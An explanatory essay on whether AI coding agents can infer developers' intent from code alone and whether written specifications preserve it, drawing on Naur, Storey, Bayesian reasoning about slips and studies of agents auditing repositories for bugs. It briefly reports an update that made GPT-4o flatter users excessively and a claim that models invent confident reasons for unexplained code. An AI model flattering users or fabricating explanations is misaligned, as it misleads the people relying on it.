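# Can AI coding agents recover what developers intended from code alone, and can specifications carry that intent?

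## Intent, behaviour and code that nobody reviewed

A coding agent is a language model that completes tasks in a software repository (a program's files and their history) by reading and editing files and running commands and tests. Some teams now have agents write all of their code, and people often accept that code without reading it closely. Whoever maintains the program afterwards, whether a person or another agent, must work out what its owners wanted in order to tell which of its oddities are faults. One proposed remedy is to keep a written specification of what the software should do alongside the code, and to have agents regenerate the code from it when the code needs to change.

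### How a repository loses its readers

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the company's agent handles a user's request. The agent searches and opens files, edits some of them, runs the tests to check the edits, and repeats the process if they didn't work. It can open anything in the project, run any command the user could run, and look through recent commits, the saved changes in the repository's history. A new session starts without the earlier conversations, so an agent that opens the repository next month has the code and any notes someone saved to a file, but not the conversation that led to the code.

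The checking step needs a way to decide whether a program's output is correct, which programmers call an oracle. An oracle can be, for example, the expected value in a test, a second program that does the same job, or a person.

In February 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for working this way while ignoring the code. Karpathy's post on X described accepting every change without reading the diffs (lists of changed lines), pasting in error messages without comment, and asking for random changes until a stubborn bug went away. Karpathy thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, limits the term to people who never look at the code, and uses "agentic programming" when models write all the code but programmers still review it.

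*Lost in Code Generation* (Cito and Bork, 2025) describes how Leonel Acevedo, who had no technical background, vibe-coded an online subscription service with the coding tool Cursor and attracted paying customers. He then reported that strangers were bypassing the subscription and filling the database with junk. Cito and Bork call software made this way a black box even to its creator.

The original request usually goes missing as well, and *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes how. A developer explains what they want, the agent proposes options, the two settle on a plan over several messages, and the developer commits the resulting code. The reasoning stays in the chat, where teammates cannot see it. Saving the last prompt would not help much, since it is often something like "Go with the first option". Chats can also expire. Claude Code keeps its local transcripts for 30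 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*.

We use "unsupervised codebase" to mean a repository that agents mostly wrote and that people accepted without reviewing it closely or leaving a lasting statement of what they wanted. It is hard to say how many exist. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted reviews on 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) that agents had opened in reasonably popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and only about 16% had a recorded human reviewer.

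In the projects where the dataset had pull requests from both agents and people, about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's had a human reviewer, so by this crude measure those projects scrutinised agents about as much as people. But roughly a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, for instance to fix a failing check, while hardly any comments on people's pull requests were. A missing review does not prove that nobody read the code, since the person who prompted the agent may have read it in the editor, and a recorded human review may consist only of "lgtm" (looks good to me).

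Other evidence suggests that work written entirely by agents is at least common. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, found that in most sessions the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it. Some teams deliberately drop mandatory review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product whose repository reached about a million lines in five months with no hand-written code. People may review its pull requests but don't have to. The team did keep design documents and plans in the repository, so it meets only half of the definition above.

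### Behaviour, intent and specification

A program's behaviour is what it does on each input, whether or not anyone wanted it. Suppose an agent wrote the line of code on a shop's website that accepts a return when fewer than 30 days have passed since the purchase. A customer who asks to return something exactly 30 days after buying it is refused, and that refusal is part of the program's behaviour.

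Intent is what the people responsible for the program want it to do, with their reasons and constraints. The owner may have asked for "thirty days" and meant to include the thirtieth, in which case the line is wrong. The owner may have wanted exactly what the line does. Or the owner may have wanted 14 days but never said so, and the agent put in 30 because many shops do. The line of code is the same in all three cases. A reader can rank them by likelihood, given what shops usually do, but can't confirm from the code which one the owner intended.

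A specification, or spec, is a written statement of intended behaviour and constraints. It can be a sentence in ordinary language ("customers may return goods up to and including the thirtieth day after purchase"), a test (a return on day 30 must go through) or a statement in formal logic. Any of these would settle the argument about day 30, but not what happens to goods bought in a sale. Programs that treat sale goods differently would all satisfy the sentence, so it is an example of underspecification. The sentence also leaves out the owner's reason for the limit. If the limit exists because a supplier stops taking stock back after 45 days, and nobody ever recorded that in the repository, then the reason is an undiscoverable fact, meaning one that can't be found by inspecting the files.

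Even a simple request can be ambiguous. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reasonable program keeps one copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, while another removes every copy of a repeated number and returns 1, 3, 4. A model will typically write the first program, which runs and looks right but is wrong for users who wanted the second. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap, and adds that writing a spec still leaves the user involved, because only the user can judge whether the spec is correct.

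Keeping the whole chat would not quite preserve the intent either. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, distinguishes developers' stated instructions from their intentions, meaning what they actually want. Developers rarely give a complete specification at the start. They refine the request turn by turn and often change direction once they see what the agent has made, so a full transcript will contain wishes that the developer later dropped.

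### Storey's three debts

Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher at the University of Victoria, places this loss in a wider account of what goes wrong with software. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) starts with a student team that got stuck in week eight of an entrepreneurship course. Simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together.

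Storey describes a software system as three layers: the goals and constraints it should meet, the code and its structure, and the understanding shared by the people around it. Shortcuts in the code that make a program harder to change later have long been called technical debt. For the other two layers, Storey adds cognitive debt, which builds up in people as a team gradually loses its shared understanding, and intent debt, which is the absence of goals, constraints and reasons from any document, test or record that a person or an agent could consult.

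Separating them is useful because they can move in opposite directions. Agents can refactor code and generate tests, so they may well reduce technical debt while the other two grow. In the shop's case, an agent could keep the returns code clean for years without anybody recording why the limit is 30 days.

Storey also argues that the debts differ in when a team can address them. A team can tidy messy code later, but intent is best recorded when people make the decision, because recovering it afterwards is difficult and sometimes impossible. For example, the source code often contains no trace of the options a team rejected. This seems plausible, but Storey's article supports it with teaching experience and earlier literature, and does not measure how much intent people or agents can recover afterwards.

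A later paper, *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026), gives a small example of the problem from Storey's own work. Storey made more than 20 commits in one evening of AI-assisted programming and recorded none of the decisions. The next day, an AI tool compared the commits with the project's records, and the top item it flagged was a design choice that contradicted an earlier decision record still marked as accepted. A colleague who joined that day and trusted the records would have learned the opposite of what the code did. An outdated statement of intent can therefore be worse than none, but the tool could flag the contradiction only because the earlier decision had been recorded.

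### Naur's theory in the programmers' heads

The idea that a program's text leaves out something essential is much older than coding agents. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" that programmers build up as they work, rather than the program itself. Naur took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can carry it out, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is as it is, and can see how a new demand would best fit in.

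Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. One group had written it, and a second group set out to extend it to a larger language. The second group had the annotated program text, extensive design notes and the first group's personal advice. But several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have wrecked the design. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it useless.

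Naur argued that the first group could not have conveyed its theory of the program through better documentation. Having the theory means recognising when a new situation resembles an old one, and he held that nobody can reduce such resemblance to a list of criteria, just as nobody can for faces or tunes. He therefore considered a program dead once the team that held its theory broke up, even if it still ran and produced useful results. He called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible" and advised new teams to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

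The evidence here is thin. It consists of a couple of cases, all with human programmers, that Naur had lived through or heard about from people directly involved. The argument about criteria may also not apply to language models. A model does not recognise similarity by following a written list of rules either, so a proof that rules are insufficient would not show that a model must fail. Naur also held that a programmer's theory connects the program to the affairs of the world it serves. This part of his view looks stronger, because much of that world (the shop's supplier, for example) may never have been recorded in the repository in any form.

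### The two claims and who holds them

This has led to two claims. The first is that a model cannot tell what needs fixing from code alone. The second is that it could if a specification were committed to the repository, meaning saved in its history along with the code.

Naur made a stronger claim about code, which he thought insufficient even with full documentation. Sean Grove, who worked on alignment research at OpenAI, made an early statement of both claims together in a 2025 conference talk. In *The New Code*, Grove (2025) called code a lossy projection of intent. Reading code does not reliably recover what the team was trying to achieve, just as decompiling a program does not recover its author's comments and variable names. Yet people who vibe code keep the output and throw away the prompts, as if, in the words of the transcript, Coconote's *Importance of Specifications in AI Development*,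 "you shred the source and then you very carefully version control the binary". Grove wanted people to keep the spec. He thought a good enough spec would let models produce the program in TypeScript or Rust as required, a practice known as regeneration.

Grove's own example is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users to an extreme degree. OpenAI's published Model Spec already prohibited this, so observers could classify the flattery as a bug to fix rather than a design choice. But the spec did not prevent OpenAI from releasing the update.

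Storey shares the worry about code, and so does Lopopolo, who writes that anything an agent can't access while it runs "effectively doesn't exist" for it. Others are more hopeful about recovering intent. Cito and Bork propose deriving diagrams and other models of a system from its generated code, though they warn against suggesting more intention than was there. *The Code of Theseus* (2026) goes further, with a framework that generates statements of stakeholder intent, requirements and architecture from the source code of more than 10,000 repositories. A coding agent then rebuilds libraries from those documents. But a faithful rebuild doesn't quite answer the objection. If the shop's owner had meant to include day 30, such a framework could still recover "fewer than 30 days" from the code and reproduce the mistake.

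*Build-and-Find* (2026) avoids this problem by setting the intent in advance. One agent builds a repository from a hidden specification, and a second agent, given only the repository and a set of questions, tries to recover the intended behaviour and design choices. The protocol also counts how much inspection the second agent needed, so recovery becomes a matter of degree and depends partly on how clearly the builder wrote the code.

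The claim that specifications can carry intent also has doubters. Naur's objection to documentation applies to specs, since a spec is more documentation. Lahiri wants specifications but distrusts those written in ordinary language, which tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit use, because no machine can check code against them. Lahiri would instead have models translate what the user wants into tests and logical conditions. Lopopolo's team found that a single large file of instructions "rots instantly", because people stop maintaining it and agents cannot tell which rules still hold. The team still kept intent in writing, but split the file into smaller documents, set up automated checks that they were current and properly linked, and regularly ran an agent to find pages that no longer matched the code.

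## What code settles about intent and what it leaves open

The logical argument that a model cannot tell what needs fixing from code alone is sound for a reader who knows nothing except the code. People and language models also draw on other knowledge when they read programs. How much of the developers' intent they can recover depends on that knowledge and on what they are willing to assume.

### Many intents for one program

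Code determines what a program does on a given machine with given libraries. For example, if a line of code on a shop's website accepts returns after fewer than 30 days, that line determines what happens to a return on any day. A bug is a difference between this behaviour and what the owner intended, so finding one requires knowledge of the owner's intent, which the code doesn't supply.

Suppose the owner cares about only days 29, 30 and 31. On each day the shop should either accept a return or refuse it, so there are eight possible intentions. The program accepts returns on day 29 and refuses them on days 30 and 31. It has no bugs under one of the eight intentions and is wrong on at least one day under the other seven. But the program is the same in all eight cases, so nobody can rule out any of the intentions by reading it, or even by running it on every day of the year.

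Every program is correct relative to the specification "do what this program does", and a developer could have intended exactly that, even for a program that refunds each customer twice. So without further assumptions, we can't tell from code alone whether it is right or wrong. A formal proof of correctness doesn't solve this, because it establishes only that a program satisfies a written specification, which may itself be wrong. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases.

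No shop wants to refund people twice, but readers know this from their knowledge of shops, which the program doesn't contain.

The trivial specification also causes trouble in practice. Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues (2006), in *From Uncertainty to Belief*, built a tool to infer which functions in a C program allocate resources, such as memory or open files, and which release them. A tool that looked only for the specification with the fewest violations could select one in which no function allocates or releases anything. It would then find no leaks and be useless. Kremenek and colleagues countered this by giving the tool an initial bias towards treating functions as allocators.

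### Adding an assumption about mistakes

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much such assumptions can help. In the shop example, with made-up numbers, someone who knows how shops work might think there is a 70% chance that the owner wanted day 30 to count, before looking at the code. The slip rate, *s*, is the chance that the person or agent who wrote the line used the wrong comparison, and we assume it is the same whichever rule the owner wanted.

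The reader then finds that the code excludes day 30. This could have come about in two ways. Either the owner wanted day 30 to count and the author slipped, which has probability 0.7 × *s*, or the owner wanted to exclude it and the author wrote the line correctly, which has probability 0.3 × (1 − *s*). The probability that the code is wrong is the share that the slip contributes to the total:

P(code is wrong) = 0.7*s* / (0.7*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*))

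With a slip rate of 5%, the probability that day 30 should count is 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.285), or about 11%. One line from a careful author is enough to reverse the reader's initial 70% confidence that it should. With a slip rate of 30%, the probability is 50%. With a slip rate of 50%, the line carries no information, so the probability stays at the original 70%.

The starting belief matters too. The table gives the probability that the code is wrong for three different starting beliefs.

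| Initial chance that day 30 should count | Slip rate 5% | Slip rate 30% | Slip rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 16% | 30% |
| 70% | 11% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 32% | 79% | 90% |

A line of code can be strong evidence of intent or no evidence at all, depending on how carefully its author wrote it. If an agent finds a surprising comparison in a careful author's code, it should usually leave it alone, or at most ask about it. The same comparison in a careless author's code is probably a bug.

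An agent can't infer the slip rate from the code either. Suppose it goes through 100 deadline checks in a large repository and finds that 32 exclude the last day. Perhaps the owners wanted exactly that in 32 cases and the author never slipped, so none of those lines is wrong. Or perhaps the owners never wanted it and the author slipped about a third of the time, so all 32 are wrong. It could also be that the owners wanted to exclude the last day in 30% of cases and the author slipped 5% of the time, which again gives an expected count of 32. To choose between these explanations, the agent needs something besides the comparisons, such as a few cases where somebody knows what the owner wanted, or an error rate from similar projects.

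People who build tools of this kind assume a bug rate. In their worked example, Kremenek and colleagues assume a 10% chance of a bug at any given place in a program, and they describe such values as rough guesses.

### The same problem with human preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a similar result about whether a machine could work out what a person wants by watching what they do. In their model, a person's behaviour comes from a reward function, which scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and errors. The observer sees only the behaviour.

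Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one can choose a planner that produces the behaviour no matter what the person wants. The planner has the same role as the slip rate in the shop. Until the observer decides how likely each planner is, the probability of the behaviour given a set of wants is undefined, so Bayes' rule cannot be applied.

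Choosing the simplest explanation of a program can't distinguish a sensible reading of what its owner wanted from the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations of behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be. For software, one is that the owner wanted precisely this program and the author made no mistakes. Another is that the owner wanted nothing in particular and the author would have written this program anyway. A third is that the owner wanted the opposite and the author got everything backwards. More generally, reversing both what someone wants and how they act on it leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity to the explanation.

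They also argue that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the absurd ones. This claim is weaker, since they offer it as a conjecture with only qualitative support. Human wants are complicated, but that doesn't show that there is a simpler way of producing the same behaviour. The result about reversal doesn't depend on this claim.

The comparison with software holds only when the reader has nothing more than a program's behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. In the formal model, anything the person says is just more behaviour to interpret, but a maintainer can normally take the owner's word that day 30 should count. A maintainer can also roughly estimate the slip rate by checking a sample of old decisions with the people who made them.

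Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A language model trained on code, bug reports and arguments about both has probably learned many of these assumptions. The theorem shows that the model needs them to infer intent, but not how often they will lead to wrong inferences.

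### What a reader needs to recognise a defect

Recognizing some defects requires very little knowledge of what the owner wanted. Almost nobody wants a program to crash or to write outside the memory it has reserved. Barr and colleagues call a check for this kind of failure an implicit oracle, since it needs neither a specification nor any knowledge of the program's subject and applies to nearly all programs. This is why a fuzzing tool can feed a program millions of random inputs and report the ones that crash it without knowing what the program is for. But Barr and colleagues point out that crashing may be acceptable or even desirable in a system designed to find crashes.

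Other defects show up as contradictions inside the repository. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues looked for places where a program's code implied two incompatible beliefs. In one Linux driver, a function used a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) and three lines later checked whether the pointer was empty. Either the pointer could be empty, which made the earlier use a potential error, or it couldn't, which made the check pointless. An observer can be sure that something is wrong without knowing which belief is correct.

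Engler and colleagues extended the method to patterns that code usually follows. If a program releases a lock after taking it in 999 cases out of 1,000, the remaining case is probably a mistake. Their checkers found hundreds of errors in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems.

In the shop, the website might refuse returns on day 30 while the program that prints return labels accepts them. An agent could tell from the repository alone that one of the two needs fixing, but not which one. If every part of the code refused returns on day 30, the agent would find no contradiction, even if the owner wanted to accept returns that day.

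Domain knowledge reveals some of the mistakes that a program makes consistently. A calendar program may treat 2100 as a leap year throughout and run without crashing, but anyone who knows the rule for century years can see that it is wrong. Agents are well placed to spot such mistakes because much of this knowledge is in books, standards and other people's code. But maintainers do not always fix the faults that a reader can recognise. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) found that agents over-report local faults such as wrong comparisons, and that most of their findings were real bugs but not the ones maintainers fixed.

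Nobody can recognise the remaining defects without knowing some undiscoverable fact. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) counts decisions, thresholds and domain constraints among such facts. *The Intent Debt* (Osmani, 2026) gives the example of an unexplained 300-millisecond "debounce", a short delay that makes a search box, for instance, wait until the user has stopped typing before it sends the query. An agent can read the number 300 in the code, but the number could be a deliberate decision about how the page should feel, the result of a benchmark, or something somebody typed once and never looked at again.

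The difference matters as soon as someone wants to change the number. Suppose users complain that the search is slow, and an agent considers cutting the delay to 100 milliseconds. If the 300 was arbitrary, this is a harmless improvement. If somebody chose it because shorter delays overloaded the server at busy times, the change will cause an outage. The agent could test 100 milliseconds and see no problem, because the test machine doesn't get the shop's customer traffic.

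Osmani describes a similar case in which an agent fixes a bug by deleting a guard clause, an early check that stops a function from continuing. Afterwards nobody can tell whether the check was necessary, because no document or commit message recorded why it was there.

Whether a fact is discoverable depends on the repository. A six-word comment next to the 300 would have made the reason discoverable, and the person who chose the number may still remember it. An agent can also sometimes guess what it can't discover. A delay of 300 milliseconds is common for search boxes, so an agent might reasonably bet that somebody copied it from elsewhere. Osmani responds that "a guess about intent isn't the intent", and that a model will invent a confident-sounding reason, which is worse than admitting ignorance. Osmani offers no measurements of how often models do this. An agent that wrote "probably a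 copied default, unconfirmed" would avoid much of the harm, but somebody would still have to confirm the guess before making a change that could take down the server.

### How far the rest of the repository narrows things down

The best reply to the logical argument is that most repositories contain much more than one bare comparison. People have always worked with incomplete statements of intent. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely developers can state what they want, observes that programmers routinely rely on libraries they have never read, with only a short README, a few function signatures and many unwritten assumptions to guide them. They usually manage, because names, comments, history and the surrounding code rule out most of the logically possible readings.

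Callers, the places where a program uses a function, can provide very strong evidence of the function's role. Kremenek and colleagues consider a program that opens a file, reads from it and closes it, and a tool that knows nothing about these three functions. The program is free of bugs under only two of the eight possible combinations of roles. In one, the opening function hands over a resource and the closing function takes it back. In the other, none of the functions does either. Using rough guesses about error rates and typical functions, they calculate from these three lines alone that the correct combination has a probability of 48%, against 28% for the runner-up.

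Each additional use of a function adds evidence about its role, and so does its name. A function with "alloc" in its name, for example, probably allocates something. The method correctly labelled 80–90% of the functions' roles in five large codebases, including the Linux kernel, without any starting labels. It was often almost perfect for functions that the program called only five times.

The same effect weakens the earlier worry about the slip rate. Suppose five parts of the shop's program exclude day 30. Even if each part's author had an independent 30% chance of slipping, the probability that the owner wanted day 30 to count falls from 50% after one part to about 3% after five. Kremenek and colleagues likewise found that crude guesses for their numbers worked well, which they attributed to the amount of data and the strong patterns in code. Numbers learned on one codebase also worked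 on another.

This depends on the mistakes being independent. If one author misread the owner's request once and repeated the misreading in five places, the five lines provide little more evidence than one would. Kremenek and colleagues also benefited from asking a question with a conventional answer. Thousands of programs open and close files in the same way, but no convention determines whether a particular shop should allow 14 days or 30.

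Names also carry information about purpose that the structure of the code may not. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in programs with uninformative or misleading ones, leaving the behaviour unchanged, and asked models to summarise the programs. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised one program as a game of Minesweeper. Without them, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned the game. Across a collection of such programs, GPT-4o's score for summarising classes (larger units of code) fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, while the best of the other three models lost 11 points.

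On solutions to programming contests, where variables tend to have names like "a" and "n", the models' scores changed by less than six points. The structure of a well-known algorithm is enough to identify it. But most business software is more like the Minesweeper program, because its operations are ordinary and the names show what they are for. The models tested are now old, and current ones may well need names less. GPT-4o also did the grading. The experiment still supports the reply, since code normally includes names.

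Names can also mislead. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names in programs with names from unrelated code. The models often described what the names suggested instead of what the program did, and neither different prompts nor extra training removed the tendency. The study tested models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so the size of the effect may be a poor guide to current agents. But a conflict between a name and the code is useful for finding bugs. If a function called "include_last_day" excludes the last day, one of the two is probably a mistake, and a reader who trusts the name will overlook it.

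Comments work in much the same way. iComment, a tool described in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), extracts rules from comments and looks for code that breaks them. Lahiri reports a more recent version, in which language models turned ordinary-language descriptions into postconditions, which are conditions that a function's output must satisfy. On a benchmark of hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects, these postconditions caught about one bug in eight, including some that an older tool for inferring them had missed. They missed most of the bugs, but a reader who knew only how the code behaved would have had no grounds for calling many of them bugs.

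In the shop example, even one piece of this evidence can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the repository also contains a help page telling customers that they may return goods on day 30, and that such a page is nine times as likely to exist if the owner wanted day 30 to count as if the owner did not. With a slip rate of 5%, the probability that the code is wrong rises from 11% to just over 50%, if the help page and the code were written independently. The commit history could instead lower that probability. If the last commit changed the line from "30 days or fewer" to "fewer than 30 days" with the message "stop accepting returns on day 30", there is little doubt that its author meant to exclude day 30.

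A model's starting belief, the 70% in the example, comes from its knowledge of similar software. This gives it an advantage over a reader who has never seen a shop's code, and the belief will be right for most shops. But it is based on what owners usually want, so it will tend to be wrong for owners who want something unusual, whose code also looks most like a mistake.

Once the evidence has narrowed the possibilities to two or three, asking the user may be the easiest way to choose among them. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they produce different outputs and asks the user which output is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, those using TiCoder judged AI-generated code correctly 84% of the time, compared with 40% without it. For the shop, TiCoder could ask whether a return on day 30 should go through,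 and the owner could answer immediately. It would be much less likely to ask about the supplier who stops taking goods back after 45 days, because programs with the same 30-day limit behave identically whatever the reason for the limit.

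## What agents find when nobody reports a bug

One way to test whether an agent knows what needs fixing is to give it a repository with no bug reports and see what it finds. In recent experiments, agents found many real faults, but only a minority of the ones maintainers went on to fix. This is weak evidence that agents misread what the developers wanted, because maintainers mostly fix the bugs they hear about and care about, and leave many others unfixed.

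### Comparing findings with later fixes

Paina and colleagues took 20 open-source repositories in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript as they stood on 1 January 2025. The repositories include software that parses database queries, draws maps and displays PDF files. They listed the bugs already in the code that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. An agent that audits the January snapshot and knows what the maintainers want should report many of the same bugs.

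The maintainers made 13,254 commits in those 18 months. A language model read the commit messages, the changes and any linked discussions, and picked out 4,296 commits that corrected the program's behaviour. It then split these into 4,763 candidate bugs, since one commit can fix several. Paina and colleagues traced the changed lines back to the snapshot and dropped any bug whose code did not yet exist. Next, a coding agent with the full history checked whether each remaining bug was present in January 2025. After they merged duplicates, 2,457 bugs remained.

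Scoring an agent means deciding whether its description of a bug matches one on the list. A quick filter discards pairs that share no lines, function names or similar wording. Gemini 3.5 Flash then judges whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix the other. On findings that experts had labelled, this method found about 98% of the true matches, and about 99% of the matches it reported were correct.

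The list of bugs is less reliable than the matching. When a model re-checked all 2,457 bugs, it rejected 209, for example because the bug had entered the code later or was not a defect. The researchers also checked 100 of the bugs by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. They rejected 12 and the model had rejected 17, with only six bugs in common. Because this agreement was weak (a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), they kept the whole list. Perhaps a tenth of the entries are wrong, but nobody knows which ones. Errors on that scale would lower an agent's score a little, but they can't explain the results.

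### Why a single audit found almost nothing

When an agent had to audit a whole repository in one session, it reported very few findings. Claude Sonnet 5 produced 86 findings across all 20 repositories and matched 0.6% of the listed bugs. GPT-5.6 Luna produced 65 and matched 0.9%. These match rates barely measure how well the models understood intent, because Sonnet would have found only 3.5% of the listed bugs even if each of its findings had matched a different one.

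Paina and colleagues then divided the source files into 740 groups and started a fresh session for each group. The agent could still open the rest of the repository, but it had only a few files to review. With only a short prompt naming those files, Sonnet 5 matched 5.3% of the listed bugs and Luna 5.8%. The full version of the method also gave the agent the files' contents, a map of which functions call which, and a description of the project written by Claude Opus 5. This raised the figures to 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 7.6% for Luna. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the agent review all the source files.

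GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort did best on the full set of repositories. It matched 20.8% of the listed bugs (its recall) with 8,285 findings, at a cost of $1,185. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest precision, with 8.1% of its findings matching a listed bug. Its recall was 15.2%, and it cost $73. Claude Opus 5 audited only five of the repositories and did about as well on them as GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort.

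Raising Luna from its lowest to its highest effort setting increased its recall from 5.3% to 17.3%, while its precision stayed close to 7%. The repository was the same each time, so it must have contained enough evidence to find the additional bugs. Low recall therefore partly reflects how much effort the agent put into searching.

Average recall varied widely by repository, from about 3% on sqlglot, which translates between dialects of the database language SQL, to over 40% on a template engine called liquidjs. One guess is that sqlglot is harder because its correct behaviour depends on what many outside databases accept, and its repository can record only some of that. Sqlglot supplied about a fifth of the listed bugs, but excluding it would raise the best recall only from 21% to about 24%.

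### Real bugs and the bugs that maintainers choose to fix

The 8% precision counts a report as correct only if it matches a bug that maintainers fixed within 18 months, so some of the other 92% of reports may also describe real bugs. Paina and colleagues used the timing of past fixes to estimate that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the snapshot's bugs within five to ten years. An agent that reported all of those bugs and nothing else would have a measured precision of only 26–47%.

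This ceiling is a rough extrapolation. The researchers fitted three curves, which gave fairly similar estimates for the first ten years but then diverged so much that one implies maintainers would eventually fix almost 750,000 bugs in 1.1 million lines of code.

Most of the unmatched findings seem to be real bugs. A panel of language models examined 900 findings from nine of the models and tried to demonstrate each bug on realistic input. The panel judged 85% of the findings valid, excluding the cases it couldn't decide. The figure ranged from 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

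One of the researchers also graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel in 93% of the cases where both reached a decision. That figure excludes the 43 findings the researcher was unsure about. Of the other 137, the researcher accepted 103, or 75%. So the panel may have been generous, but even if all 43 doubtful findings were wrong, more than half of the 180 were real.

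Maintainers may choose not to fix a real bug. Suppose the shop's returns page crashes when an order contains no items. Almost anyone would call that a fault, but customers can't place empty orders, so nobody sees it and the owner may not care. Suppose the program also cuts off the last line of the address on return labels for one country. Parcels go missing, customers complain and the owner has it fixed within a week. An agent that reports the crash but misses the label problem has not necessarily misunderstood the owner, because it may never have looked at a printed label.

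The kinds of bug that agents and maintainers find fit this picture to some extent.

| | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of bug** | | |
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| **What it takes to see the bug** | | |
| A particular input | 74.3% | 83.9% |
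| A particular environment, such as a software version | 10.8% | 4.7% |
| Timing, concurrency or heavy load | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| A person looking at the output or using the interface | 3.8% | 0.7% |

Differences in what people and agents can observe explain only part of the gap. Maintainers hear from users who run the software on many different machines and look at its output, while the agents mainly read code. But about three quarters of the bugs that maintainers fixed needed only a particular input to trigger them, which an agent could have tried.

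Agents' findings also overlap with each other much more than with the maintainers' list. Within a typical type of bug, two runs of Luna overlapped about six times as much as a run did with that list. Other models tended to find the same listed bugs as Luna. They found 87% of the listed bugs that all nine of the compared Luna runs found, but only 5% of those that none of the runs found.

Paina and colleagues argue that the list reflects maintainers' priorities, because if maintainers were only short of time, the bugs they left unfixed would be of the same types as the ones they fixed. This is a reasonable argument that lack of time isn't the whole explanation. But the types could also differ because users notice some kinds of bugs more than others. Neither maintainers' priorities nor what users notice is the same as intent. A maintainer may intend a function to handle zero correctly and still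 never fix the bug that stops it from doing so.

An appendix to the study defines a bug as a defect that a maintainer would fix if shown it along with a ready-made fix, but the study didn't ask any maintainers. Its results therefore don't show that agents misread intent, which would require maintainers to look at the agents' findings and say that the program was supposed to work that way.

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues came closer to such a test. Their agent works out general properties that code should have (for example, sorting a sorted list should leave it unchanged), then tries many inputs to find violations. It found bugs in the widely used Python packages NumPy, SciPy and Pandas. After checking the findings by hand, the team began reporting them. The developers soon patched several, so they evidently agreed that the behaviour was wrong.

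When Paina and colleagues ran the same tool with Luna on their Python repositories, it matched only 0.9% of the listed bugs. So a tool can find bugs that maintainers are glad to fix and still score close to zero on this kind of test. However, we can't calculate an acceptance rate from "several" patches, and the team filtered the reports before sending them.

Documentation can also serve as the standard for what code should do. In each of the 2,389 tasks in *TestExplora* (2026), drawn from 482 repositories, a model must write tests that expose differences between the code and its documentation, without seeing any sign of the known defect. This approach depends less on which bugs maintainers considered important, but it can only cover intent that somebody wrote down.

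Two of the four researchers behind the 20-repository study work for LogicStar, which sells a bug-finding system and advertises it as better than general coding agents. The company benefits if those agents look poor at finding the bugs that matter. The finding that most of the agents' reports are valid is less favorable to the company.

### What a bug report adds

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports*, asked agents to fix bugs as well as find them. They built 1,663 tasks, known as Active-SWE, from past bug fixes in 87 popular repositories and removed the reports that prompted the fixes. The agent receives a list of the files the original fix changed and has to find and fix the important bugs in them. It succeeds if the tests from the original fix pass.

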